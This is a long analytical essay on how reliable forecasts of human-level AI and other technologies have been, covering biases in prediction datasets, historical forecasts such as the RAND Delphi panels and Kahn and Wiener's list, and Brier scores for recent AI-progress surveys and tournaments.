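Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the published dataset had no column for who was an expert. Eight columns recorded how a person had reached a prediction, with labels such as "causal model", "philosophical argument" and "expert authority". A mark under "expert authority" apparently meant either that an expert had relied on intuition or that a non-expert had relied on experts, but Armstrong and Kaj Sotala had treated it as a mark for experts. The numbers fit this explanation, because exactly 62 predictions had the mark and 33 didn't. Both agreed that the finding rested on an error, and Sotala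 suggested it had happened this way.

The mistake put some experts who explained their reasoning among the non-experts. The AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel were classed as non-experts, while Brad Darrach, the journalist behind the disputed *Life* quotation, was classed as an expert. I. J. Good, Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and two others appeared in both groups. Similar predictions from the two groups are unsurprising when some of the same people are in both, though these repeat entries made up only a little over 10 percent of the data. Grace found about ten obviously doubtful labels, and another 30 entries were doubtful for other reasons.

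Armstrong then counted the predictions again using AI Impacts' classification of the forecasters. AGI researchers work specifically on general intelligence, and the AI researchers in the table are everyone else in the field.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% (7 of 13) | 8% (1 of 13) |
| AI researchers | 27% (6 of 22) | 23% (5 of 22) |
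| Futurists | 47% (7 of 15) | 20% (3 of 15) |
| Others | 13% (1 of 8) | 50% (4 of 8) |
| All | 36% (21 of 58) | 22% (13 of 58) |

Armstrong gave only the percentages. The counts are the smallest whole numbers that produce them, and they also add up to his overall figures, so they are probably right. With so little data, a gap as large as the one between 54 and 27 percent would appear by chance about one time in nine even if AGI researchers and other AI researchers were equally likely to name a date 10 to 25 years ahead.

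The recount doesn't show that experts and non-experts differ, either. In the two groups of researchers combined, 13 of 35 predictions (37 percent) fall in the 10-to-25-year range, compared with 8 of 23 (35 percent) among futurists and others combined. These percentages are close only because the futurists resemble the AGI researchers and the remaining non-experts don't. The evidence for the original finding was invalid, but nobody has established the opposite. Even a valid comparison of dates would be weak evidence about accuracy, since non-experts might have taken their dates from experts.

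In April 2025, almost nine years after Grace's correction, Google DeepMind repeated the original finding in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* as part of its argument for preparing for a wide range of dates. The disagreement among experts supports that advice even without the finding.

Armstrong and Sotala also had reasons independent of the spreadsheet to distrust the dates experts gave. Research on expertise suggests that people judge well when they repeat a task and quickly learn whether they were right. People who predict when human-level AI will arrive usually get no feedback. The kind of work that remains also matters. Managers can often predict how long a project will take if it needs only labour and money, but nobody is good at predicting when a new idea will come. Many forecasters had calculated when computers would match the brain's processing power and assumed that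 AI would follow, without showing that no new ideas were needed.

### Optimists entering the field

People who expect rapid progress in AI are more likely to make a career of it, and those who think general intelligence is within reach are more likely to work on AGI. AI researchers may therefore have been more optimistic than other people before they studied the subject. This distorts a collection of predictions if the optimists also publish more of them. In the edited dataset, AGI researchers made 13 of the 41 predictions since 2000, far more than their share of the field.

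If this bias exists, AGI researchers should give earlier dates than other AI researchers, and outsiders should give the latest dates. Predictions made since 2000 follow this order, with medians of 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for the six people in the "others" group. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats these gaps as rough upper limits on the bias, which puts the limit at about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers. The gap between other AI researchers and outsiders is several decades, but six people are too few for a reliable estimate.

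The gaps are only upper limits because knowledge could also explain them. AGI researchers may have given earlier dates because they had noticed something others had missed. The futurists' median of 2030 is some evidence against this, since most of them had no comparable technical knowledge and more likely shared the AGI researchers' enthusiasm. But enthusiasts can be right, and expert surveys have recently moved towards earlier dates, making the AGI researchers' 2033 look less extreme than it did ten years ago. A forecaster who automatically adds 20 years to every AGI researcher's date assumes that these researchers knew nothing extra, which the dataset can't show.

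### Short dates being published more

The published record probably contains too many early dates. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in a century, who may never mention it. Publishers also prefer surprising or alarming claims.

Collectors of predictions can worsen the bias toward early dates. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes a bet between Kurzweil, who said that a computer would pass for human in conversation (the Turing test) by 2029, and Mitchell Kapor, who said that none would. The original dataset included Kurzweil's prediction but not Kapor's. It also contained several estimates of 70 years from people who had apparently chosen between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never". The collectors recorded only those who chose 70 years, so the question largely determined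 the result. Collectors can't repair other omissions. If ten people write books about life in 2050, those who expect AI before then will mention it, and those who expect it later probably won't.

This problem should affect surveys less because respondents don't choose the subject and are usually anonymous. AI Impacts therefore compared survey medians with public statements by similar people. The AI researchers Kruel interviewed gave a median of 2062, compared with 2051 for public statements, and a survey of AGI researchers gave 2040, compared with 2033. The largest gap was 23 years, for a survey of people mostly outside the field. But the AGI researchers Kruel interviewed gave a median two years earlier than comparable public statements, and three other surveys showed no clear difference. AI Impacts roughly estimates that publication makes the median of public statements too early by less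 than a decade.

The true effect may be somewhat larger. Survey respondents are usually asked for the year when AI becomes more likely than not, but a public statement may only mention a later year that the speaker happened to be discussing. The comparison treats these years as equivalent, which makes the people who made public statements look less optimistic than they were.

The gap also seems to have been wider in the past. All six pre-1980 public predictions in the edited dataset put AI less than 30 years away, but the most common answer in Donald Michie's 1972 survey was more than 50 years. A reader who relied on those six predictions would have badly misjudged what most of the field thought, though six is a very small sample and some of them were older than the survey.

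These biases are too small to explain the worst early forecasts. Adding two decades for optimism and one for publication would move Good's predicted date of 1978 only to 2008, which has also passed. The biases are also no larger than some effects of question wording. Sarma and colleagues report that asking about the same definition in different ways can shift survey dates by 10 to 15 years.

### Forecasters' own lifespans

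In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, gave a talk about colleagues who expected to upload their minds into computers. She had compared the dates they predicted with the years they would turn 70, and the two matched closely. If they were right, each would live just long enough to avoid death by uploading. She didn't keep the data. The journalist Joel Garreau noticed a similar hope in other predictions about technology, and in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007) Kevin Kelly turned the pattern into a "law" that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the forecaster's lifetime.

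Kelly's own evidence was weak. He collected predictions of the singularity, the point at which AI far surpasses humans. Even assuming that the forecasters would live to 100, he found that only about half expected it before they died.

In AI Impacts' version of the dataset, forecasters' ages have practically no correlation (−0.017) with how long they expect to wait for human-level AI. If they were choosing dates early enough for AI to save them, older people would predict much shorter waits. Someone aged 30 might say 50 years, and someone aged 65 might say 15. Armstrong and Sotala compared predicted dates with life expectancy directly and found that only 12 of 55 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. Some would fall there by coincidence, since the predictions were spread over many decades.

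There is no good reason to correct AI forecasts for this effect. Maes may still have been right about her colleagues, because mind uploading, unlike human-level AI by itself, would save a person from death. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* also draws this distinction.

### Always 20 years away

A date about 20 years off is convenient for a forecaster because it is close enough to make their work seem important, but they will probably have retired before anyone can check it. Armstrong's *AI timeline predictions* (2012) found that more than a third of predictions placed AI 15 to 25 years away. That range fitted the data better than the one in the common joke that new technologies are always 20 to 30 years away.

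The pattern looks weaker in the recount. In the original count, 36 percent of predictions were 16 to 25 years ahead. In the recount, 36 percent were 10 to 25 years ahead, and a wider range will naturally contain more predictions. The alleged bias is that forecasters keep saying 20 years as time passes, whatever they learn. A peak isn't evidence of that, because if the best available estimate in 2010 was 2030, careful forecasters in 2010 would also have said 20 years.

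Good's central estimate for the arrival of AI stayed roughly 20 years away. It was 20 years in 1959, 16 in 1962 and 24 in 1970. The evidence that forecasters in general follow this pattern is mixed. Predictions from before and after 2000 have similar distributions, and the correlation between the year of a prediction and the predicted wait is only 0.13. But most of the predictions were made within 20 years of one another, so there was little time for a trend to appear. The six from before 1980 were more optimistic than the rest. All six were below the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2 percent of the time. This may be partly because pessimists in those days tended to call AI impossible, which left no date to record.

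Armstrong and Sotala also found that the predicted waits in the 15 failed predictions were distributed much like those in the whole dataset, and inferred that newer predictions probably suffered from the same errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this doesn't follow. Suppose that in 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, one person predicts AI in 10 years, another in 20 and a third in 30. By 2012, three of the 10-year predictions have failed, but only two of the 20-year predictions and one of the 30-year predictions. Half of the failures are 10-year predictions, although these make up only a third of all the predictions. Failed predictions should therefore have shorter waits than the whole set, even if forecasters never change their behaviour. If the two distributions look the same, that is evidence that later forecasters made fewer long predictions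 than earlier ones.

In expert surveys since 2016, the expected wait for HLMI has shrunk rather than stayed fixed. AI Impacts' median year for HLMI was 2061 in 2016, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The 2023 figure comes from 2,778 researchers surveyed in Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median in the December 2024 survey was 2042, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to 38, then 24, then 18, a drop of 27 years in eight years. A median can move because different people answered, which is why *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* includes only people who made at least two forecasts. But Sarma and colleagues found the same shift towards earlier dates in prediction markets and in models based on computing power, so a change of respondents is unlikely to explain all of it.

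AI Impacts found weak evidence that forecasters tend to predict that AI is about 20 years away, and little evidence that a bias causes this. A reasonable forecaster's median date can also move later as years pass without success. It would be a mistake to add a fixed number of years to a forecast just because it names a date 20 years away.

### Averaging the errors

The ratio of actual to predicted wait measures error more directly, but it is hard to average across AI forecasts. Good's 1962 forecast predicted a wait of 16 years, and 64 years have passed without the event, so its ratio is at least 64 ÷ 16 = 4. That minimum was about 3.1 in 2012, and the final ratio will be 5 if the event comes in 2042. An average that includes the forecast as a 4 therefore uses the current minimum in place of the final ratio.

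Forecasts with later dates are also hard to score. Suppose that in 2012 one person expected AI in 10 years and another expected it in 40. By 2026 the first forecast has a ratio of at least 1.4, but the second is still open. If a scorer leaves out the open forecast, only the one that was too early remains, and forecasters look more optimistic than they were. If the scorer counts 2026 as the arrival date, the second forecast gets a ratio of 0.35 and looks far too pessimistic, though it may turn out to be exactly right.

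Even complete results need to be averaged carefully. If AI arrives in 2032, the ratios will be 2 and 0.5, so one person's prediction will have been too early by a factor of two and the other's too late by the same factor. The ordinary average is 1.25, which wrongly makes the pair look optimistic overall. With the geometric mean, the square root of 2 × 0.5, the two errors cancel out and the result is 1.

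Counting several forecasts by the same person gives that person's opinion too much weight. Good's four forecasts from 1959 to 1970 have minimum ratios of 3.4, 4, 1.7 and 2.3. With Herbert Simon's 3.3 from 1960 and Marvin Minsky's 2 from 1967, the average of all six is 2.8, and Good's forecasts make up two-thirds of the weight. If only one of Good's forecasts is kept, the average ranges from 2.3 to 3.1, depending on which one the scorer chooses. AI Impacts' ten-year rule reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because Good's first and last forecasts were 11 years apart and could both stay.

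A more serious problem remains even with one entry per person, because all forecasts of the same event are scored against the same date. If human-level AI arrives in 2035, that date will determine the error of every forecast in the dataset, and a ten-year delay would raise all the ratios. However many forecasts the dataset contains, it can show how forecasters did on one unusually hard problem, but not how far off technical forecasts usually are. Measuring that requires predictions about many different events that have already happened.

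## Comparing forecasts in other technical fields

Early AI researchers expected human-level AI too soon, but this could be a common mistake in young technical fields. Old forecasts about medicine, transport, energy and weapons can help test this, because many of the predicted events have now happened or missed their dates. Published assessments of accuracy range from below 10 percent correct for one well-known futurist to "respectably high" for a set of military forecasts. Some of that difference probably comes from who chose the forecasts and what the scorers counted as a success.

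### The RAND panels of 1964

Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, collected forecasts for the next fifty years from 82 people, about half of them staff or consultants of the RAND Corporation. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again. Six panels covered science, population, automation, space, weapons and the prevention of war. Each panel went through four rounds and returned about 15 questionnaires per round, so every median date is based on a few people's answers.

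The panellists proposed the events, and Gordon and Helmer shortened the list. The science panel's first questionnaire asked for inventions that were urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. A list made this way can include inventions that arrived late or never, but not ones that nobody had thought of, so it will tend to make forecasters look more optimistic than they were.

For each event, respondents divided their probability among several periods. Gordon and Helmer used these probabilities to work out the year by which each respondent gave the event a 50 percent chance, then took the panel's median. Later readers can compare these dates with what happened.

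The automation panel first considered computers becoming the most significant intelligence on earth. Gordon and Helmer then asked instead when a machine would be able to comprehend standard IQ tests and score above 150. The median answer was 1995, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025. In the last round they explained that "comprehend" meant only responding to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The median moved to 1990, and the middle half narrowed to 1984 to 2000. Some of that change may have come from the panellists seeing one another's answers, or from changes in who took part.

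In 2000, no computer could perform as forecast on an IQ test. Chatbots that could read both a question and a diagram became widely available in 2023, so the wait was at least 59 years, or 2.3 times the 26 years forecast. That ratio is lower than the 3.3 for Herbert Simon's 1960 forecast, but Simon was predicting machines that could do any human work, which is a much harder target than an IQ test.

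The table shows how some of the panels' other dates turned out. These items illustrate the range of outcomes and aren't a random sample. Gordon and Helmer listed events in order of their median dates, so the positions of the Moon landing and translation in the list give a range of dates for each.

| Event | Median forecast | Outcome by December 2026 | Actual wait divided by predicted wait |
|---|---|---|---|
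| People land on the Moon and return | 1968 to 1970 | 1969 | About 1 |
| Automatic translation with correct grammar | 1974 to 1979 | About 2016, when Google Translate adopted neural networks | About 3.5 to 5 |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | Not yet | At least 2.8 |
| Limited control of regional weather | 1990 | Not yet | At least 2.4 |
| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | Not yet | At least 2 |
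| Correcting some hereditary defects is feasible | 2000 | First clear success of gene therapy in 2000 | About 1 |
| World population reaches 8 billion | About 2100 | 2022 | About 0.4 |

The Moon landing was relatively easy to forecast because the US government was already funding the programme. Gordon and Helmer thought the space panel's close agreement about the next 15 years reflected the programme's firm timetable. The same panel expected people to fly past Mars and Venus by 1984 and to land on Mars by 2000. Governments never funded those missions, and neither forecast came true.

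The population panel made the opposite mistake, predicting 5.1 billion people for 2000, when there were about 6.1 billion. Extending the 1960s growth rate of about 2 percent a year would have given a closer estimate of about 6.4 billion.

In *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, written for RAND, Bauman (2020) counts automated translation among the study's predictions that had come true, although it arrived roughly 40 years late. A translation business planned around the panel's date would have failed. Bauman also attributes the prediction of gravity control to a single panellist, although the 1964 report includes it among the developments with a median date before 2100.

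Gordon and Helmer also asked for the year by which respondents were 90 percent confident that an event would have happened. The wait until that year was typically 1.8 times the wait until the 50 percent year. Applying this typical ratio gives 90 percent dates of roughly 2004 for fusion (1.8 × 22 = 40 years) and 2011 for the IQ machine (47 years). Those dates have passed too, which suggests that the panellists' ranges were too narrow as well as too early.

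Repeated questioning brought the panellists' forecasts closer together but did not make them right about fusion. When Gordon and Helmer repeated a question, the range containing the middle half of the answers typically narrowed to about five-eighths of its original width. For fusion, the final range was 1980 to 2000, so about three-quarters of the respondents thought it had at least an even chance of arriving by 2000.

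### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts from industry and universities to rate each forecast. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, the judges worked independently, and about 45 percent of the forecasts were accurate.

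The judges rated each forecast on a scale from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for a prediction that seemed absurd. A 2 meant a good prediction had come true, and a 3 meant the predicted event hadn't happened yet but still might. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. If six judges gave a forecast a 2 and the other two gave it a 3, the average would be 2.25 and the forecast would count as a failure, even though three-quarters of the judges thought the event had happened. If four judges gave it a 1 and four gave it a 3, the average would be 2 and it would count as a success, even though only half the judges thought the event had happened. Muehlhauser guesses that a better way of combining the ratings wouldn't change the overall picture much.

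Whether a vague forecast was counted as correct depended on how each judge read it. The judges largely agreed about direct satellite broadcasts to homes, but not about "new techniques for keeping physically fit". They also differed greatly in how many of the 100 forecasts they thought had come true. The study measured whether each innovation had happened by 2000, not how early or late it came, so one that arrived in 2003 counted as a failure, the same as one that has never arrived, such as human hibernation.

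Albright also divided the forecasts into nine fields. About 80 percent of the computer and communication forecasts were correct, compared with less than half in the other fields. He attributed the difference to sustained trends in computing, where falling costs made further innovation cheaper and allowed more people to contribute.

Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, reached a similar conclusion about the work of Kahn's institute. Someone in 1966 who extrapolated from past progress would have greatly overestimated later progress in materials, transport and medicine, and underestimated it only in electronics. Kay also pointed out that some inventions, such as automated grocery stores, were technically feasible but failed because people didn't want them. Counting those predictions as errors about what technology could do would make the forecasters look worse than they were.

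Forecasts about computers in general held up well, but AI forecasts don't deserve more trust just because AI runs on computers. One of Kahn and Wiener's best-rated forecasts was the "pervasive business use of computers", which mainly required existing machines to become cheaper and better. Simon and Minsky, by contrast, were predicting abilities that nobody yet knew how to produce, so even people who wrote computer programs for a living could be badly wrong about thinking machines.

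Kahn and Wiener were also much too confident. They wrote that one could find a responsible opinion that each innovation on their main list was very likely by 2000, and that they would probably agree in 90 to 95 percent of cases. They may not have meant this as a probability, but they gave a second list of "less likely" innovations even odds, "give or take a factor of five". Muehlhauser takes this to mean probabilities from 17 to 83 percent, which would put everything on the main list above 83 percent. Only 45 percent of the main list came true. By comparison, untrained people answering general knowledge questions are usually right 70 to 80 percent of the time when they claim to be 90 percent sure.

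We don't know whether other experts in 1967 would have done better because, as Muehlhauser notes, nobody asked a comparison group about the same 100 innovations. If such a group had expected only 20 of them, getting 45 right might have required insight, even though the stated confidence was too high.

### Experts, trends and distant dates

Kahn and Wiener's list reflects the judgement of two people at one institute. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) took forecasts from government documents and other sources and tested whether nine attributes affected their accuracy. It also recorded how much interpretation each forecast needed to make it measurable. Government forecasts needed the most interpretation but succeeded about as often as the others.

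Only two of the nine attributes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts for the near future were more accurate than those for the distant future, and quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were more accurate than qualitative ones. However, the events that experts predicted were the most likely to happen at all. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when.

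They also found that forecast dates were as likely to be too late as too early. This is the best evidence here against the idea that technologists are always too optimistic. But the result could depend on how the scorers treated events that hadn't happened yet. For example, ten events might be forecast for 2000, with three happening in 1995, three in 2005 and four still not having happened. The errors would balance for the six events that happened, but seven of the ten forecast dates would be too early.

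Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others in this study too, and Fye and colleagues couldn't explain why from their data. Albright found the same pattern in a different set of forecasts, which makes it more believable.

Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis Longterm Forecasts* describes similar findings from earlier work that the Tauri Group, a consulting firm, did for the US Defense Department. There too, technology forecasts for more than ten years ahead were less accurate than shorter ones, and quantitative forecasts did best. Carie Mullins was also one of Fye's co-authors, so the two sets of findings aren't independent confirmations. The Open Philanthropy Project later commissioned a study of at least 400 long-range forecasts to see whether the findings held outside technology.

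Human-level AI is harder to predict from a trend than the price of a computer. A forecaster can extend the growth of computing power, but also needs to know how much human-level AI requires. Muehlhauser found that estimates of the brain's computing power differ by many orders of magnitude. If computing power for a fixed price doubled every two years, a 1,000-fold uncertainty in the amount required would make the date uncertain by ten doublings, or about 20 years, even with a perfect forecast of computing power.

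Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, reached a more favourable verdict on long-range forecasting. They assessed forecasts of military technology in 2020 that several authors had published in the 1990s, mainly in the open literature, and found their accuracy "respectably high". Because the forecasts all targeted 2020, they are better evidence of how well forecasters predicted what would exist by about then than of how many years early or late each technology was. The assessment also appeared two years before the target date, though that is a small part of a 20-to-30-year horizon.

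Military forecasters may have an advantage because weapons take a long time to develop, and some of the technologies of 2020 were probably already in development in the 1990s. This would make their task more like predicting the Moon landing than predicting fusion. Kott and Perconti warned that assessments by different groups are hard to compare if their methods differ, so their result doesn't show that military experts were better forecasters than Kahn and Wiener.

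Forecasters can also be too optimistic over a much shorter period. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) asked contributors to a 1969 Delphi study to review their predictions. The forecasts already looked over-optimistic, and many contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project. People reviewing their own work have reasons to be lenient, which makes this unfavourable result more convincing.

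### Fusion power and powered flight

Muehlhauser suggested that people who have no idea when a technology will arrive usually say 10 to 50 years, because a sooner date seems implausible without a clear path and a later one seems overconfident. He proposed checking this by collecting successive forecasts for other technologies. Fusion, the release of energy by joining light atomic nuclei, is a useful case because predictions of it go back as far as predictions of AI.

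In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. In December 2022 a laser experiment in California produced more energy from a fuel capsule than the lasers had delivered to it. If this counts as controlled fusion, it took 67 years instead of 20, about 3.4 times as long as he predicted. The experiment was still far from a power plant, because the lasers drew much more energy from the grid than the capsule released.

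In 1964 the RAND science panel forecast fusion power by 1986, 22 years away. In 1976 planners at the US Energy Research and Development Administration gave dates that depended on funding. They expected a demonstration plant by about 1990 with the greatest useful effort and by about 2005 with a moderate effort, and thought that one might never be built on a low budget. The government didn't provide the money that the earlier dates required, so scoring those dates as ordinary failures would be unfair. I. J. Good's 1959 forecast of an artificial brain was similarly conditional.

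The predicted waits were 20 years in 1955, 22 in 1964 and between 14 and 29 in 1976. This fits Muehlhauser's suspicion, but three forecasts aren't enough to confirm it. The dates could also have moved because physicists learned how hard it was to confine a hot plasma. Delays continued even after engineers had a detailed design. In 2006 the partners in ITER, the large international fusion experiment, planned to produce their first plasma in 2016. By 2024 they had moved the start of research operations to 2034.

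In powered flight, by contrast, an early forecast was too pessimistic. Wilbur Wright said in a 1908 speech that he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that people "would not fly for fifty years". The brothers flew in December 1903, after about two years, so the ratio of the actual wait to the predicted one was 0.04. Wright was recalling a private remark seven years later, and he had made it at a discouraging time, so it may not have been a considered forecast. Still, few people in 1901 knew more about the problem than he did.

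Ernest Rutherford, whose experiments had revealed the atomic nucleus, was also wrong about nuclear energy. In 1933 he dismissed the idea of getting useful power from transforming atoms as "moonshine". Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor nine years later. Rutherford had good reasons to doubt the method he knew, since firing particles at atoms used far more energy than it released. But Leo Szilard soon thought of a different method, a chain reaction in which each split nucleus sets off others. Hubert Dreyfus made much the same mistake about AI in 1965, when he judged what was possible by the methods he knew.

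People retell the stories of fusion and flight because the outcomes were surprising, so we can't use these cases to estimate the size of a typical forecasting error. They do show that an expert can be too optimistic or too pessimistic when a technology still depends on a new idea.

### Whether old long-range forecasts can teach us much

In 2019 Muehlhauser returned to the subject and concluded that it was hard to learn much from past long-range forecasts. Many were too vague to score, few came with probabilities, and there was usually no comparison group to show which predictions had been difficult. The forecasting methods and the kinds of events predicted also differed from those that interest people now. Kahn and Wiener's list, one of the better-documented examples, has most of these problems.

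Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, was more optimistic in 2022. He had commissioned researchers to collect and score predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He judged Asimov's record impressive, Heinlein's poor and Clarke's somewhere in between. He thought the overall record was fine and that people were wrong to dismiss long-range forecasting as hopeless.

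The software engineer and blogger Dan Luu disagreed later that year. He scored a group of well-known futurists and found that the great majority of their predictions were wrong. He also thought the scoring Karnofsky had relied on was too generous. Scorers can reach very different results for the same forecaster. Ray Kurzweil counted most of his own predictions for 2009 as correct, whereas Luu put Kurzweil's accuracy below 10 percent.

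Karnofsky's evidence is enough to reject the claim that nobody can say anything useful about technology decades ahead. It is much less useful for predicting when transformative AI will arrive, because a writer can correctly describe a future invention without knowing its date. Luu's stricter scoring is a better guide to how much to trust a confident futurist, but futurists often become famous by making bold predictions, and more cautious experts may do better.

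Muehlhauser's doubts are most persuasive against using this record to derive a single correction. If a forecaster expects human-level AI in ten years, multiplying by Wright's ratio gives about five months, the Moon landing's ratio gives about ten years, and the ratio for the RAND panel's fusion forecast gives at least 28 years. AI researchers in the 1960s were clearly not alone in their optimism, but the size of the correction depends on whether the remaining work is more like building a rocket or confining a plasma.

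## Scoring recent forecasts of AI progress

Since 2016, forecasters have made many predictions about AI that give the probability of a verifiable event by a deadline a few years away. Many of those deadlines have passed, so researchers can measure the errors in AI forecasts directly, without waiting for human-level AI.

The usual measure is the Brier score. The scorer counts an event as 1 if it happened by the deadline and 0 if it didn't, subtracts this from the forecast probability, squares the difference and averages the results. For three forecasts, the sums might be:

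- 80 percent, and the event happened: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- 30 percent, and it didn't: (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09
- 10 percent, and it happened: (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81

The average is 0.94 ÷ 3 = 0.31. Lower is better, and answering 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25, so this forecaster did worse than that because one confident mistake outweighed two good forecasts. The score doesn't show the direction of an error, since giving 90 percent to something that doesn't happen also scores 0.81. A scorer has to compare what forecasters expected with what happened to find out whether they expected AI too soon or too late.

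### Expert surveys in 2016 and 2022

In its 2016 survey, AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay, would become feasible for AI. For each task, the researchers estimated how many years it would take for the chance of feasibility to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the results, noted that many of the predicted dates fell within a decade, so the forecasts could be compared with actual progress to test the experts' reliability.

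Levermore (2023) ran this test six and a half years after the survey. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year, so he compared what the experts had expected to be feasible after five and a half years with what laboratories had publicly achieved by February 2023. He judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had been met. The experts' probabilities implied about 9, and their Brier score was 0.21.

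He also tested whether the experts' forecasts were generally too early or too late. Multiplying every predicted wait by 1.5 would have worsened their score to 0.27, and dividing by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29. Changing the waits by a factor of 1.2 in either direction also made the score worse, so the test shows no sign of the over-optimism of the 1960s.

The experts' score of 0.21 was only slightly better than the 0.22 they could have got without knowing anything about the individual tasks, by expecting 9 of the 32 milestones and giving all 32 the same 28 percent chance. They judged the overall pace well but were not much good at predicting which tasks would come first. Levermore thought progress had been faster than the experts expected in writing and coding, and slower in games and robotics.

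Levermore's method was a little harsh on the experts. They gave AI a 10 percent chance of writing good Python code within 3 years and a 50 percent chance within 10, and he counted this as 10 percent. When AI did write good Python code, the penalty was 0.81. A straight line between the two points gives about 24 percent after five and a half years, which would have reduced the penalty to 0.57. Levermore estimated that such shortcuts raised the experts' overall penalty by 5 to 10 percent.

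The verdicts on individual tasks are also disputed. Levermore decided that AI could not yet get high marks for a high-school essay, but the blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, counted this as achieved in 2023, the year the experts had expected. In comments on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, readers argued over whether AI could already translate as well as a bilingual person or transcribe as well as a human. Levermore's 90 percent confidence interval for the number of milestones met ran from 7 to 15, so the experts may have expected somewhat too much progress or considerably too little.

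The wording of the question also affects the forecasts. The researchers gave a median of ten years when asked when AI would have an even chance of composing a top-forty song, but said 27.5 percent when asked how likely this was within ten years. Levermore scored only answers to the first type of question, so his result doesn't show how well the researchers would have done on the second.

One of the survey's largest misses came after he had finished. The experts' median forecast was that AI would take 50 years, until 2066, to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal. If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 counts, it took ten years, and the ratio of actual to predicted wait is 0.2. But the experts had put a 10 percent chance on success within ten years.

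In 2022 AI Impacts asked the same questions, mostly of different researchers, and the answers look much worse. By Alexander's count, nine milestones arrived earlier than the median forecast and none arrived later. The experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10 percent chance of arriving so early. Three had already happened before the survey, including expert poker, which AI had mastered in 2019 but the researchers expected in 2027. About three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT met five more, which the median forecasts had put four to ten years away.

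The count of nine to none exaggerates the difference between the two surveys. Alexander wrote in 2023, and the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so no milestone could yet have been late. In addition, five of the nine surprises came from a single product. But the researchers did not know about things that had already happened, which is hard to excuse and suggests that many of them were guessing.

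Alexander suspects that experts tend to name whatever waiting time sounds reasonable. Suppose a researcher always says "about six years" for a moderately hard task, and AI masters one such task in 2022. The answer will look perceptive if the researcher gave it in 2016 and foolish if they gave it in 2022. Between the two surveys, the forecast date for the median milestone moved three years later. It would have stayed the same if experts had kept to their original dates, and moved six years if they had kept naming the same waiting time. So some of the 2016 survey's success was probably luck.

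### The 2022 tournament

Skilled forecasters also underestimated AI progress in this period. From 2021 to 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran contests to predict benchmark scores. Sarma and colleagues report that the true scores on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, fell far out in the upper tail of the forecasts. Superforecasters made the largest errors. By the second year, the machine-learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

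The largest test of such forecasters is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to answer 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The table gives the probabilities for what AI actually achieved, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

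| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each row counts as an event that happened, the Brier scores are about 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. Both are far worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50 percent every time. The median superforecaster expected olympiad gold in 2035, 13 years away, and the median expert expected it in 2030, 8 years away. It took about three years, which is roughly 0.2 times the superforecasters' predicted wait and 0.4 times the experts'.

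These errors are large, but they are closer to one big surprise than to four independent ones, because better language models produced all four results. Anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 was likely to get every row of the table wrong.

The same people expected too much of climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 32 times the true amount, and the experts' was 60 times. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. General skepticism about new technology therefore doesn't explain their errors about AI.

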